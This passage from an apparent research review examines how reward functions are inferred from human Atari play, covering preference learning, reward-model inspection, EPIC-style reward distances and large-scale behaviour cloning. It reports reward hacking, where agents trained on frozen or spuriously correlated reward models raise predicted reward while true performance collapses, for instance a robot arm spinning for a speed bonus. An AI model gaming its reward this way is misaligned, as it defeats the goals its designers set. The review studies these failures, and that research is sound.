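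The learning algorithm also has a large effect. Without demonstrations, Ibarz and colleagues' agents scored 1,600 in *Enduro* and 3,000 in *Beam Rider*, while Christiano and colleagues' agents scored 0 and 10,000 with a similar number of comparisons.

#### How well the reward fitted the score

The researchers also compared the learned reward with the true one by summing each over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps and plotting the sums against each other. A perfect reward model would put every point on a straight line. With the simulated judge, most games came reasonably close, especially over the longer stretches. The shorter stretches are more relevant to the score rule because they show whether the model rewards the right events at the right times.

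The model had trouble with scores of different sizes. In *Seaquest*, the comparisons didn't capture how much more the player earns by collecting all the swimmers and surfacing than by shooting enemies. In *Enduro*, where points accumulate with speed, the model mostly learned about important events such as crashes. That was enough for good driving, but the model could not tell apart many clips whose scores differed only slightly.

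With human judges, agents did about as well as with the simulated judge in most games, better in *Beam Rider*, and clearly worse in *Breakout*, *Pong* and *Montezuma's Revenge*. In those three games the learned reward also failed to match the score. This was partly because the human judges mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs, which did little harm in most games but a lot in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

The judges also had goals of their own. In *Montezuma's Revenge* they penalised deaths, which don't lower the score, and the agent became passive. In *Pong* and *Breakout* they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. The contractors were told to judge only the outcome visible in each clip. A researcher who uses a judge's choices instead of a player's therefore still needs a model of how people depart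 from the score.

#### When the reward model stops changing

In the main experiments, judges kept answering questions as the agent improved. To test the reward on its own, Ibarz and colleagues froze the final reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. This did not work significantly better than the original training in any game, and it worked much worse in *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. The agents in those games found behaviour that raised their predicted reward while their true score collapsed, which is called reward hacking.

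When judges are still answering, they see the new behaviour and mark it as bad, which corrects the reward model. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models. But an experiment on recovering the score from recordings has to end with a fixed reward function, because there is nobody to correct it afterwards. T-REX and D-REX also train their agents on a fixed reward, and *Imitating the Imperfect* warns that such an agent may reach situations that the demonstrations never covered. The T-REX and D-REX results suggest that this doesn't always lead to failure. With score-based rankings, T-REX failed completely only in *Hero* and *Montezuma's Revenge*, two of the three games in which Ibarz and colleagues' frozen models failed.

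### Play or judgement?

The clearest evidence comes from testing the same method with and without demonstrations. When Ibarz and colleagues removed the demonstrations and kept the comparisons, agents did much worse in *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Private Eye* and *Q\*bert*. They made no progress in *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. Demonstrations hurt performance in *Enduro* and made little difference in the other four games.

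In most of the four games that benefited, an agent rarely finds points by chance. In those games, the agent learned from the demonstrations how to reach places where it could score, and from the comparisons what to value there. In some runs the demonstrations also affected the reward directly, because the program automatically labelled them as better than the agent's early play. This helped in the three games that are hardest to explore and hurt in *Breakout*, where the tester played poorly.

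T-REX relies more heavily on the recordings because its reward model trains only on them. Yet BCO received the same recordings without the ranking and scored below their average. The two methods differ in other ways, but the ranking lets T-REX use the worse recordings as examples of what to avoid. Brown, Coleman and colleagues found a similar pattern in small grid worlds. Rankings gave Bayesian REX a large advantage over Bayesian IRL when the demonstrations were poor. Bayesian IRL, which uses no rankings, did significantly better when there were more than five demonstrations and all were optimal.

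D-REX is the best evidence for how well a score function can be inferred from play without score-based judgements, and its results are mixed. It scored 95 points in *Breakout*, against 221 for T-REX, even though its demonstrations were better, and 248 against 587 in *Enduro*. In *Beam Rider* it beat T-REX by 7,220 to 3,336. So a ranking by true score is not always necessary, but without one the agent can score less than half as many points. D-REX also used demonstrations from programs, whose play got worse as noise increased, and human recordings may not show the same pattern.

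*Imitating the Imperfect* proposes a method that infers how skilled each demonstrator is from the recordings, without a ranking or that assumption. Human Atari datasets contain the variation in skill that such a method needs, both between players and within a beginner's first session.

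## Inspection: what the learned rewards respond to

An agent's score is only indirect evidence about the reward function it was trained on. In *Beam Rider*, *Breakout* and *Q\*bert*, agents trained with a reward of 1 per step beat the best demonstration. Researchers can learn more by examining the reward model itself, for example by changing part of the screen and checking whether the predicted reward changes.

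### Editing the picture

Eric Michaud, Adam Gleave and Stuart Russell inspected learned rewards in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, using a learning task much easier than IRL. They trained a network to predict the true reward at each step from screens of an expert agent's games. There were no players' mistakes to misinterpret and no potential function left undetermined, so any strange result had to come from the network or its training data.

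Researchers used two main tools on Atari screens. An occlusion map shows which parts of a picture affect the predicted reward. To make one, a program blurs one small region at a time and records how much the prediction changes. A counterfactual input is a picture that a researcher edits by hand to test a specific guess about what the network has learned.

Michaud and colleagues' simplest example was a grid of 11 by 11 pixels with a goal block in one of two corners. The agent earned a reward of 1 for moving onto the block. The network received pictures of the grid before and after each move. Calculating the true reward requires both, because the first shows where the goal is and the second shows whether the agent is on top of it. But the network's output depended almost entirely on the second picture. They guessed that it had learned the shortcut of outputting 1 if no goal block was visible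 and 0 otherwise.

Tests on edited pictures confirmed the guess. When the goal block was erased, the output was close to 1 even though the agent had not reached a goal. When a second goal block was added, the output was close to 0 even though the agent was standing on the first. Adding many blocks made it strongly negative.

Agents trained on this reward still did almost as well as agents trained on the true one, even in a new grid with goal blocks in both corners. There the model gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less than 0 elsewhere, so reaching a goal was still the best option. The paper suggests exposing the error by adding an object that deletes every goal block. An agent trained on the learned reward would go to that object and earn nothing.

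### The score display

The Atari models received the last four frames and learned to output 1 when a point was scored and 0 otherwise. The occlusion maps showed that the output depended mostly on the ball in *Breakout* and mostly on the score display in *Seaquest*.

The cause was a difference in timing. *Seaquest* updates its score display in the same step as the reward, so the network only has to detect that those pixels changed, without reading the digits. *Breakout* updates its display one step later, so the digits don't help predict the current reward.

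Michaud and colleagues then removed the display without retraining the models. The *Breakout* model's output stayed correct, while the *Seaquest* model's became much noisier. They also trained agents with and without the display, for 10 million steps each, and measured their true scores:

| Game | Display | Agent trained on true reward | Agent trained on learned reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
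| *Breakout* | Shown | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| *Breakout* | Removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| *Seaquest* | Shown | 1,746 | 712 |
| *Seaquest* | Removed | 934 | 540 |

These scores would not have revealed the problem. Removing the display lowered the *Seaquest* agent's score by 24% with the learned reward and by 47% with the true reward, which came straight from the emulator. The table also doesn't show how much results varied between runs. The *Breakout* model rewarded the right moments, but the agent trained on it scored only 39% as much as one trained on the true reward.

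A model that detects changing digits is useless for recovering the score, even if it matches the clipped reward at every step. The digits can also mislead IRL methods, even though these methods receive no reward labels.

### What to hide from the program

Michaud and colleagues recommend removing the score display when testing reward learning on Atari games. Brown and colleagues had already masked it in their T-REX experiments, because the network might otherwise have learned to rank clips by counting the digits. This would work quite well, since better recordings tend to show scores with more digits.

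They masked the number of lives in every game too, along with other counters:

- in *Beam Rider*, the sector number and the number of enemy ships left
- in *Enduro*, the lower half of the dashboard, which shows the car's position in the race
- in *Seaquest*, the number of divers found and the oxygen meter
- in *Hero*, the power level and the inventory.

It is worth checking any Atari result for the same precaution, since without it a close match between predicted and true reward may come from the score digits on the screen. Sound matters too if the recordings include it, because a noise that always accompanies a hit identifies the scoring step as reliably as the display does. Only the program's copy needs editing, since the players should see and hear the normal game to learn what scores.

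### Progress instead of points

Even a masked screen contains signs of how many points the player has earned. Brown and colleagues searched a set of recordings for the screens to which each T-REX model gave the highest and lowest reward:

| Game | Highest predicted reward | Lowest predicted reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Beam Rider* | The player destroys an enemy ship | An enemy shot destroys the player's ship |
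| *Breakout* | Many bricks are gone and the ball is about to hit another | All the bricks are still there |
| *Enduro* | The car passes another car | The car falls behind |
| *Seaquest* | The submarine is fairly safe | An enemy is about to hit the submarine |
| *Space Invaders* | All the invaders are gone and the barriers are intact | The game has just started |

They took these screens and the accompanying occlusion maps as evidence that the networks had learned relevant features. I agree, but a network can learn relevant features without learning the score rule. The screens with the highest predicted reward in *Beam Rider* and *Enduro* resemble scoring events, although the *Enduro* model also responded to the odometer, which the mask had left visible. The highest and lowest screens contrast safety with danger in *Seaquest*, and late with early play in *Breakout* and *Space Invaders*. The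 *Space Invaders* model did extrapolate sensibly, since it gave high reward to a screen with all the invaders cleared, which no demonstration had achieved.

A reward for progress can be equivalent to the score. Suppose every brick is worth 1 point, the discount factor γ is 0.99, and a model gives a reward of 0.01 at every step for each missing brick. Breaking a brick then earns 0.01 now and at every later step, for a discounted total of 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1. In a game that never ends, this reward is a potential-shaped version of the score.

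But real games end, and if one ends 100 steps after a brick breaks, that brick has earned the agent only about 0.63, which gives the agent an extra reason to stay alive. A bigger problem is that when the last brick breaks, a new wall appears and the number of missing bricks drops to zero, so an agent trained on this reward does better by leaving the last brick alone.

### Accurate predictions and bad behaviour

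Causal confusion means relying on something that accompanies reward but doesn't cause it. A related error occurs in *CoinRun*, a platform game where the coin is always on the right. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites the game as a case where agents can learn to run right rather than to get the coin.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) provides the most systematic evidence about reward models. Its reward models learned from comparisons between recordings, as in T-REX, but the experiments used simulated robots instead of Atari games, and the networks received lists of measurements instead of pictures.

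The researchers produced the recordings by training an expert on the true reward and adding different amounts of noise to its actions. For the largest training set, they paired 324 recordings with one another, which gave 52,326 comparisons, all labelled using the true reward. They tested each model on 1,770 comparisons between new recordings, then trained an agent on the learned reward for a million steps.

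| Task | Test comparisons predicted correctly | Success of agent with learned reward | Success of agent with true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave a higher total to the agent that failed than to the one trained on the true reward, so poor reinforcement learning didn't cause the failures. In the reaching task, the failed agent's total was 45.0 and the other agent's was 3.4.

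The reaching agent folded its arm and spun. Its inputs included distractor features, which are measurements that don't affect the true reward, such as the joints' angles and speeds. In the training recordings, high speed was slightly correlated with high reward, so the model gave a small bonus for speed. The agent then spun much faster than any recorded arm, until the bonus outweighed the penalty for missing the target. Removing the distractors improved performance drastically, and the agent did worse the more of them Tien and colleagues left in.

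Removing distractors didn't help the feeding agent, because the model's error involved a relevant measurement. In nearly all the recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The model learned that moving further in that direction was always better, so the agent pushed the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

The test comparisons could not reveal these errors because the recordings used for them were of the same kind as those in the training data. Some models with 99.5% accuracy on the test comparisons produced worse agents than models with 98.5%. Testing an Atari reward model on held-out human recordings would have the same problem, because human games don't show what an agent will do once it starts exploiting the reward.

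Masking too much can also keep the model from learning the reward. When Tien and colleagues hid the information about the food, the feeding agent's success rate fell from 97% to 4%. The task was still possible, since an agent trained on the true reward with the same restricted view succeeded 99% of the time, but the model could no longer learn what the reward depended on. Masking the diver count in *Seaquest* carries this risk, because surfacing with all the divers is worth much more. I would always hide the score, but keep any counter the score rule might depend on and use edited screens to check how the model responds to it.

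Scratching failed for a different reason. The model had every measurement it needed but didn't learn the right combination of contact, movement and gentle force. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added a ready-made signal for a successful scratch. Hitting an invader also depends on a combination, because the shot and the invader have to be in the same place at the same time. The *Breakout* model of Michaud and colleagues learned such an event from pixels, but it was given the true reward at every step.

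Reward learning doesn't always lead to causal confusion. In a running task where the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, reward models trained on the larger datasets roughly agreed with the true reward. Atari score rules are also short, but they depend on events that are harder to identify than speed.

### A distance between reward functions

Gleave and colleagues call their distance between reward functions EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It is 0 for two functions that differ only by shaping and scale, and can be as high as 1. The calculation has three steps:

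1. Remove the shaping by computing C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM for each transition. Here m(x) is the average reward for taking a random action in state x and landing in a random state, and M is the average of m over all states. Any potential changes R and these averages by amounts that cancel.
2. Calculate the correlation ρ between the two functions' values of C over a chosen set of transitions. Correlation ignores scale and constant shifts.
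3. Convert it to a distance, √((1 − ρ) / 2).

The two-decision game shows the effect. Shooting in A scores 10, collecting in B scores 30, and waiting and skipping score 0. Step 1 also needs rewards for impossible moves, such as going from B back to A, so let each action score the same wherever it leads. With equal weight on A, B and "game over", and no discounting, m is 5, 15 and 0, and M is about 6.7. The table gives the values of C for the four possible transitions:

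| Reward function | Shoot | Wait | Collect | Skip | Distance from score function |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score function | 13.3 | 3.3 | 8.3 | −21.7 | 0 |
| Score function with a potential of 20 on B | 13.3 | 3.3 | 8.3 | −21.7 | 0 |
| Clipped: 1 for shooting, 1 for collecting | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.21 |
| Swapped: 30 for shooting, 10 for collecting | 13.3 | −16.7 | −1.7 | −11.7 | 0.44 |

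An agent would shoot and collect under all four functions, so we could not distinguish them by its score. But EPIC separates the clipped and swapped versions from the true one. Without step 1, the shaped version would have looked worst, with a distance of 0.63.

EPIC can also compare rewards learned by different methods. Gleave and colleagues did this in a simulated maze where the agent has to get around a wall. On transitions from random play, a model trained on true reward labels had an EPIC distance of 0.04 from the true reward, and one trained on comparisons had a distance of 0.07. Two versions of adversarial IRL, which learned from expert demonstrations, had distances of 0.57 and 0.78.

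The policies that adversarial IRL trained alongside its rewards reached the goal about as well as an agent with the true reward, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1 against its −5.2. But new agents trained from scratch on the finished rewards got −27.3 and −30.7. The IRL runs had only 100,000 steps of demonstrations, while the other methods had millions of labelled steps. Still, IRL can produce good play together with a reward function that is far from the true one.

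#### Which transitions to compare

The distance depends on which transitions step 2 uses. In the two-decision game, a flawless player only shoots and collects. If the comparison uses only those two transitions, the clipped and swapped functions both get a distance of 0. This is an extreme case, because two points always have a correlation of 1 or −1, but larger problems have the same weakness.

Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to show that the measured distance between two rewards depends on the transitions used to compute it. Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives more than the real goal does. Its distance from the true reward was 0.00005 on an expert's transitions and 0.017 on random play. The distance was 0.40 when they mixed expert and random moves within each game, so that the transitions included the spot. The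 choice of transitions hardly affected the rankings of their learned rewards, but those rewards differed a lot in quality.

Tien and colleagues found that the choice of transitions can reverse the ranking of reward models whose distances from the true reward are similar. On the transitions used to train the reward models, a model that had learned from partly wrong labels was closer to the true reward than one that had learned from correct labels (a distance of 0.136 against 0.165). On transitions from agents trained on these rewards, it was further away (0.164 against 0.130). An Atari comparison should therefore include the trained agent's games as well as the human recordings.

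A small distance limits how much return an agent can lose by training on the wrong reward, even in a changed game, if the chosen transitions cover what the agents do. But with γ = 0.99, the limit is at least 1,600 times the product of the distance and the typical reward size, so it guarantees little unless the distance is tiny.

Step 1 also combines states at random, which is a problem for Atari screens because it may need the reward for jumping from the first screen of one level to the middle of another. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* reduces this problem with a distance called DARD, which uses a model of the game to choose more realistic transitions.

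Leaving out the missing transitions also causes errors. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) demonstrated this with eight states and randomly shaped versions of one reward. Step 1 should give the same value for every version. It did when the sample contained all the transitions, but the standard deviation was 2.8 with a third missing and 7.4 with about three quarters missing. The paper's proposed distance, SRRD, averages mainly over transitions like those in the sample and adds terms that cancel most of the remaining shaping. In the paper's grid tests, SRRD identified equivalent rewards from much smaller samples than EPIC or DARD needed.

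These distances all ignore shaping, so the reward of 0.01 per missing brick has an EPIC distance of 0 from a score of 1 per brick. A researcher who wants the score rule also has to check the inferred reward at the step when each event happens.

No one seems to have made an EPIC-style comparison between rewards inferred from human Atari play and the true score function. The closest experiment seems to be one by Nyanhongo and colleagues on *Montezuma's Revenge*, which compared inferred rewards only with one another. They inferred rewards from the human recordings in the Atari Grand Challenge dataset with three IRL methods, including adversarial IRL, and used the distances between those rewards to identify which agent had produced a set of recordings. This worked 68% to 72% of the time, and removing the shaping raised the accuracy by only a few percentage points.

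## Larger scale: imitation of thousands of hours of play

Most of the Atari experiments described so far inferred rewards from a few hours of play or less. Since 2022, several groups have trained game-playing models on thousands of hours of human play, and some on tens of thousands. Nearly all of this work is behaviour cloning, so it doesn't produce a reward function. But some IRL methods start from the player's action probabilities, which a good clone supplies.

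### Labelling video with button presses

Behaviour cloning needs recordings that include the player's inputs, and most online video doesn't have them. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) filled in the missing inputs for *Minecraft* videos using an inverse dynamics model, a network that predicts from video the action the player took at each frame.

Inferring which button the player pressed is easier than cloning because the network also receives the frames after the press. If the cannon in *Space Invaders* is further left in the next frame, the player probably pressed "left". A clone has to predict the press from earlier frames alone, which requires some idea of what the player intended.

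The procedure had four steps:

1. Contractors played *Minecraft* while software recorded the screen, keys and mouse.
2. The researchers trained the inverse dynamics model on 1,962 hours of these recordings. On contractor play that it had not trained on, it got 90.6% of key presses right.
3. They collected about 270,000 hours of online video and kept about 70,000, discarding parts with overlays such as the player's face and parts from other game modes.
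4. The model labelled this video with actions, and the researchers trained a clone with 0.5 billion parameters on the result.

The inverse dynamics model needed about a hundredth as much data as a clone trained on the same recordings. Even 100 hours of contractor play was enough to train a fairly accurate inverse dynamics model.

Baker and colleagues used contractors' play instead of the agent's own because a weak agent may never reach the situations in the videos. For Atari, an inverse dynamics model would help when a researcher can't restore the exact state shown in the footage and test each action in the emulator.

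Wrong labels matter more for IRL than for cloning. If one label in ten is wrong and players make a certain move once in a thousand frames, the frames mislabeled as that move can outnumber the real examples. A clone can play well even if it gets that move's frequency wrong, but an IRL method uses the frequency to estimate how bad the move is.

The *Minecraft* clone learned to chop down trees, hunt animals and swim. It made an average of 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. Some of that gap may come from the data, since people in online videos may play differently from contractors. The clone's prediction loss on the contractors' recordings started to rise after seven of its 30 passes through the data, but its play did not get noticeably worse.

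### Game agents in 2025 and 2026

Yue, Green and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels to Play*, used an inverse dynamics model to train Pixels2Play-0.1, a single clone for many 3D games. In a test with only a tenth of the labelled recordings, adding automatically labelled video cut the perplexity on new recordings from 1.40 to 1.08. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss, so the typical probability that the clone gave to the player's actual input rose from 71% to 93%. They judged the clone's play only by watching it, and rated it at novice level.

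Its open successor, described in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (Yue, Salia and colleagues, 2026), comes in sizes from 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters. In a hovercraft game built for testing, the largest model finished a lap in 36.8 seconds on average and the smallest in 41.1. In a simple shooting game, the largest scored 26.6 net hits and the smallest 25.3, a difference well within the variation between runs. Human judges also counted mistakes, such as hitting walls and missing targets, in *Doom*, *Quake* and two Roblox games, and larger models made fewer.

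One *Quake* maze has three red buttons that the player must press to open a door. The models often missed at least one, and the instruction "press the red button" raised their success rate substantially. Skipping a button changes only a few frames of a recording, so it adds little to the prediction loss, even though the door stays shut. A clone could neglect a rare Atari bonus for the same reason.

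*NitroGen* reads the player's inputs from controller displays in the video and gets 96% of button states right. Its model has 500 million parameters and completes some of the tasks in many kinds of games without extra training. The researchers also left one 3D role-playing game out of the pretraining data, then trained on 30 hours of it. Starting from the pretrained model rather than an untrained one improved success by 52% in combat, 25% in navigation and 5% in tasks specific to that game. Score rules are also specific to each game, so experience of other games may help less with scoring than with controls.

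ByteDance's *Game-TARS* (2025) builds on a model that already handles pictures and text. It reports about twice the success rate of the previous best model on *Minecraft* tasks and, in unfamiliar 3D browser games, results close to those of people new to the game. Some of the recorded players said what they were thinking at least three times a minute, so the recordings contain evidence of what players believed, as do the students' spoken recollections in the 2026 Atari dataset.

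| Source | Human play | Games | How the researchers got the inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Atari-HEAD* | 117 hours | 20 | Recorded them |
| Baker and colleagues | About 70,000 hours | 1 | Inverse dynamics model |
| Yue and colleagues, 2026 | Over 8,300 hours | Many 3D games | Recorded them |
| *NitroGen* | 40,000 hours | Over 1,000 | Controller displays in the video |
| *Game-TARS* | Over 20,000 hours | Many | Recorded them |

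The newest addition, *GameHorizon Suite* (2026), labels gameplay with short operations, medium-term goals and long-term strategies, and tests models at each level.

### How imitation improves with scale

The most careful scaling study on Atari, *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games* (Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues, 2023), used programs as demonstrators. It trained a PPO agent on each of eight Atari games and recorded about a billion samples of its play. It also recorded 55 billion samples from AutoAscend, a hand-written program that plays the dungeon game *NetHack*. It then trained clones of these programs, with 1,000 to 5 million parameters for Atari and 200,000 to 200 million for *NetHack*.

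For each amount of computation, they tried several network sizes. A small network can process more samples but may be unable to represent the policy, while a large one gets through too few samples. The best size is in between. The loss and return at the best size fit two curves:

Loss = aC⁻ᵏ + b

Return = 1 / (cC⁻ᵐ + d)

C is the amount of computation, and the other letters are positive constants fitted separately for each game, though b can be zero. As C grows, the loss falls towards b and the return rises towards 1/d. In *NetHack*, ten times as much computation is best used to train a network about four times as large on about 2.5 times as many samples.

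The clones reached the demonstrator's average score in all of the eight Atari games except *Space Invaders*. The fitted ceiling was the demonstrator's average. This supports jacob_cannell's prediction that a clone stops improving at the level of the player it copies, at least when that player is a program.

Tuyls and colleagues estimate that Atari games usually need fewer than a billion samples. *Atari-HEAD* has far fewer for each game, so a shortage of data may partly explain why clones trained on human recordings play so badly.

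The *NetHack* fit made accurate predictions. A model trained on 40 billion samples had almost exactly the predicted loss, and two others scored slightly higher than predicted. But the best clone averaged 7,784 points in the role used for comparison, against 17,274 for AutoAscend, and the fitted curve levels off well below AutoAscend's score. One likely reason for the gap is that AutoAscend keeps track of the past. The clones' predictions kept improving considerably with longer inputs, up to about 4,000 steps.

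Human players also remember things that four stacked frames don't show. They differ from one another too, whereas each clone in this study copied a single program. The researchers chose games that award points fairly often and warn that scores may not improve smoothly in other games. They also kept the learning rate constant to save computation, which makes the exact exponents uncertain.

For human play, Yue and colleagues fitted the perplexity of key presses in their 2026 data to the number of training frames, D:

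Perplexity = 1.111 + (17 / D)^0.2336

At the full 500 million frames, the second term is about 0.018, and halving it would take about 19 times as much data. The fit uses five dataset sizes and one model size, and the floor of 1.111 is an extrapolation.

Even a clone that had learned everything it could would not get below the floor. Part of the floor is the players' own randomness, which IRL needs in order to infer Q-value differences. But the floor also includes choices that depended on information the clone didn't receive, such as a plan the player made a minute earlier, and IRL would wrongly treat those choices as random.

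Larger models also relied less on copying the previous action. To measure this, Yue and colleagues replaced about half the frames in a recording with frames from other scenes in the same game but kept the record of earlier actions. The predictions of larger models trained on more data generally changed more, which suggests that these models were using the frames. This pattern did not hold for models trained on only 30 million frames. A clone that mostly copies the last action would be a poor basis for IRL because its probabilities wouldn't reflect what the player gains from each choice.

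### What a better clone gives IRL

IRL can use a clone's probabilities to estimate Q-value differences, as the theory section explained. The clone's excess loss, which is its loss above that of the exact policy, equals the average KL divergence between the player's choices and the clone's. With 500 million frames, the fit above implies an excess loss of about 0.016.

In state A of the two-decision game, where β = 0.1 and shooting is worth 10 points more than waiting, an excess of that size corresponds to an error of about 4 points in the inferred difference. Errors in rare moves are even harder to notice. If a player makes a move once in 1,000 visits and the clone predicts it twice in 1,000, the loss rises by only 0.0003, but the inferred Q-value of that move is off by about 7 points. A clone can therefore predict play almost perfectly and still estimate the moves' values only roughly.

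A large dataset also covers more rare states and more levels of skill. But pooling players can cause errors. Suppose half the recorded choices in the two-decision game come from a player with β = 0.1 and half from one with β = 0.01. A perfect clone of the pool shoots 63% of the time and collects the prize 76% of the time. An observer who treats the pool as one Boltzmann-rational player infers that the advantage of collecting over skipping is 2.2 times that of shooting over waiting, when it is actually 3 times.

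To avoid this, the researcher can give the clone a label for each player, so that it learns separate probabilities for each. Differences in patience between players could then help identify the reward.

A good clone can also spare researchers the heavy computation of retraining a policy after every change in the reward. Cao and colleagues' formula converts the clone's probabilities directly into a reward function once the researcher has chosen a value for each state. Methods that still need reinforcement learning can start from the clone. In Baker and colleagues' version of *Minecraft*, collecting one log requires 60 attack actions in a row, so an untrained agent almost never does it. Their clone collected logs, and with further reinforcement learning it made diamond tools, which take proficient players more than 20 minutes to make.

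Existing game agents aren't ready to use for this because their training methods can distort the probabilities. *NitroGen* keeps only stretches of video in which the player gives some input at least half the time. A model trained on them will underestimate how often people wait, so IRL would infer that waiting is worse than it is.

*Game-TARS* halves the weight of an action each time the player repeats it, because repeats make up over 90% of the data. By the fifth repeat, the weight is 1/32. If players repeat the action 90% of the time at that point, a clone that fits the weighted data perfectly gives that repeat a probability of only 22%. The clone's raw output therefore differs from the human policy, though a researcher who knows the weights can correct for this.

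Timing errors can be worse. The same paper describes recordings in which the inputs arrived slightly late, so each was paired with a frame that already showed its effect. A clone trained on such data can learn to recognise the player's last action instead of predicting the next one. Its loss would be low, but its probabilities would be weak evidence of the player's preferences.

Even a perfect clone of human play isn't enough to distinguish the score function from its shaped versions or to determine what players believed, so cloning more play doesn't solve either problem.

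### Inferring the preferences of drivers

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) infers what drivers care about from the routes they took. Barnes and colleagues believe it is the largest published study of IRL in a real-world setting. Each road segment is a state and each turn is an action. The reward for a segment is zero or negative, and a trip ends when the driver reaches the destination.

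The road network has about 200 million states, and training used 110 million routes. The largest reward model has 360 million parameters, most of which are separate adjustments for individual connections in the network. Training the final worldwide model took 1.4 years of graphics-processor time, spread over many processors.

The slowest step in this kind of IRL is predicting routes again after every change in the reward. If the model assumes that drivers always take the best route, a standard shortest-path algorithm can find it quickly. But drivers are inconsistent, so this assumption works poorly on noisy data. The model can instead assume that drivers choose randomly among all routes and take better ones more often. This is more robust but slower to compute.

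Receding horizon inverse planning assumes random choices for the next few steps and the best route after that. With ten random steps, it gave the most accurate routes in the comparison and trained 70% faster than assuming random choices all the way. The researchers also split the world into regions, trained a reward model for each, and merged road segments that have only one way out.

A predicted route counted as correct only if it matched the driver's whole route. Worldwide, accuracy for cars rose from 42.8% with travel times and hand-tuned penalties to 49.6%, a relative gain of about 16%. In nine test cities, the relative gain for mopeds and other two-wheelers was about 24%.

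Little of this gain came from the new algorithm, which beat the next-best IRL method by only 0.4% for cars and 0.2% for two-wheelers. The size of the reward model mattered more. With the same algorithm, accuracy for cars in the test cities rose from 45.5% with a simple linear reward to 50.3% with the largest model.

A large reward model can also learn to compensate for errors that have nothing to do with preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate never closes. Drivers used the road, so the model learned a large positive adjustment for the gated segment. This improved the directions, but it wasn't evidence that drivers prefer gated roads. In an Atari game, a mistake in the researcher's model of how shots move could produce a false reward in the same way.

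The routes also did not determine the cost of each road. Suppose we subtract two minutes from the cost of every road into a junction and add two minutes to the cost of every road out of it. Any trip through the junction has the same total cost as before. For trips that start or end there, the cost of every possible route changes by the same amount, so the choice of route stays the same. This is potential shaping, and even 110 million trips to different destinations can't rule it out. It doesn't affect directions, which depend only on comparisons between whole routes.

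IRL is easier on roads than in Atari games. The map lists every state and shows where each turn leads, and most junctions offer fewer than ten choices. The app knows the driver's main goal, the destination, so IRL only has to infer preferences between ways of getting there. In Atari, the researcher has an emulator but no list of states, and no shortest-path algorithm can search every possible playthrough. The same screen rarely repeats exactly, so the model can't learn a separate reward for each one from repeated visits.

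Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that some of their learned rewards don't reflect drivers' true preferences. They had no true reward function to compare the learned rewards with, and route accuracy can't show how many of them are wrong.

### Adding preferences to a large clone

A clone trained on many players learns all their goals at once. *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (Jelley, Cao et al., 2024) studied this in *Bleeding Edge*, a team combat game for Xbox. At the start of a match, each player runs across an island to one of three pads that launch players into the main area. The researchers wanted an agent that always went to the same pad.

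An agent with 103 million parameters, trained to imitate 9,875 hours of ordinary human play, reached one of the three pads 56% of the time and favoured the middle one, as people did. Further training on 300 successful runs, split equally among the pads, raised the success rate to 89% and led the agent to use all three about equally.

The goal came from an automatic judge that compared runs, preferring those that reached the chosen pad over those that reached another pad, and ranking runs that reached no pad last. A reward model trained on only about 100 of these comparisons agreed with the judge on over 90% of pairs from new runs. It worked better with the clone's internal representation of the game than with random features of the same pictures. The researchers then trained the clone with reinforcement learning on the reward model and report that it learned to reach the preferred pad consistently.

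For Atari, this suggests that a large clone could greatly reduce the number of judgements needed to learn a reward. But the information about which pad to prefer came from the judge rather than the play. The reward model also gives one number for a whole run, so it doesn't identify the moment that earned the reward, which would be necessary to recover a score function.

### A data budget for one Atari game

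*Bleeding Edge* shows that collecting nearly 10,000 hours of human play from one game is realistic. At 60 frames a second, 100 hours of Atari play contain 21.6 million frames and 10,000 hours contain 2.16 billion. If the program chooses an action on every fourth frame, 10,000 hours contain 540 million choices, within the range that Tuyls and colleagues found useful for Atari.

These totals overstate the information about rare events. Suppose a bonus target occasionally appears, and the player can shoot it or wait. As in state A of the two-decision game, β is 0.1 and shooting is worth 10 points more than waiting. The table shows how many of these choices a dataset would contain, and the standard error of the inferred point difference if the player model is correct.

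| How often the choice comes up | 100 hours: choices | 100 hours: error | 10,000 hours: choices | 10,000 hours: error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every 10 minutes | 600 | 0.9 points | 60,000 | 0.09 points |
| Every hour | 100 | 2.3 points | 10,000 | 0.2 points |
| Every 100 hours | 1 | No useful estimate | 100 | 2.3 points |
| Every 10,000 hours | Probably none | No estimate | 1 | No useful estimate |

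For an event that comes up at least once an hour, 100 hours of play would give at least a rough estimate of the difference between the two moves. For an event that comes up every 100 hours, the researcher would need the larger dataset. The table also assumes that the choice is identical each time. In a real game, the cannon and the invaders are in different places each time, and a network has to generalise across those positions.

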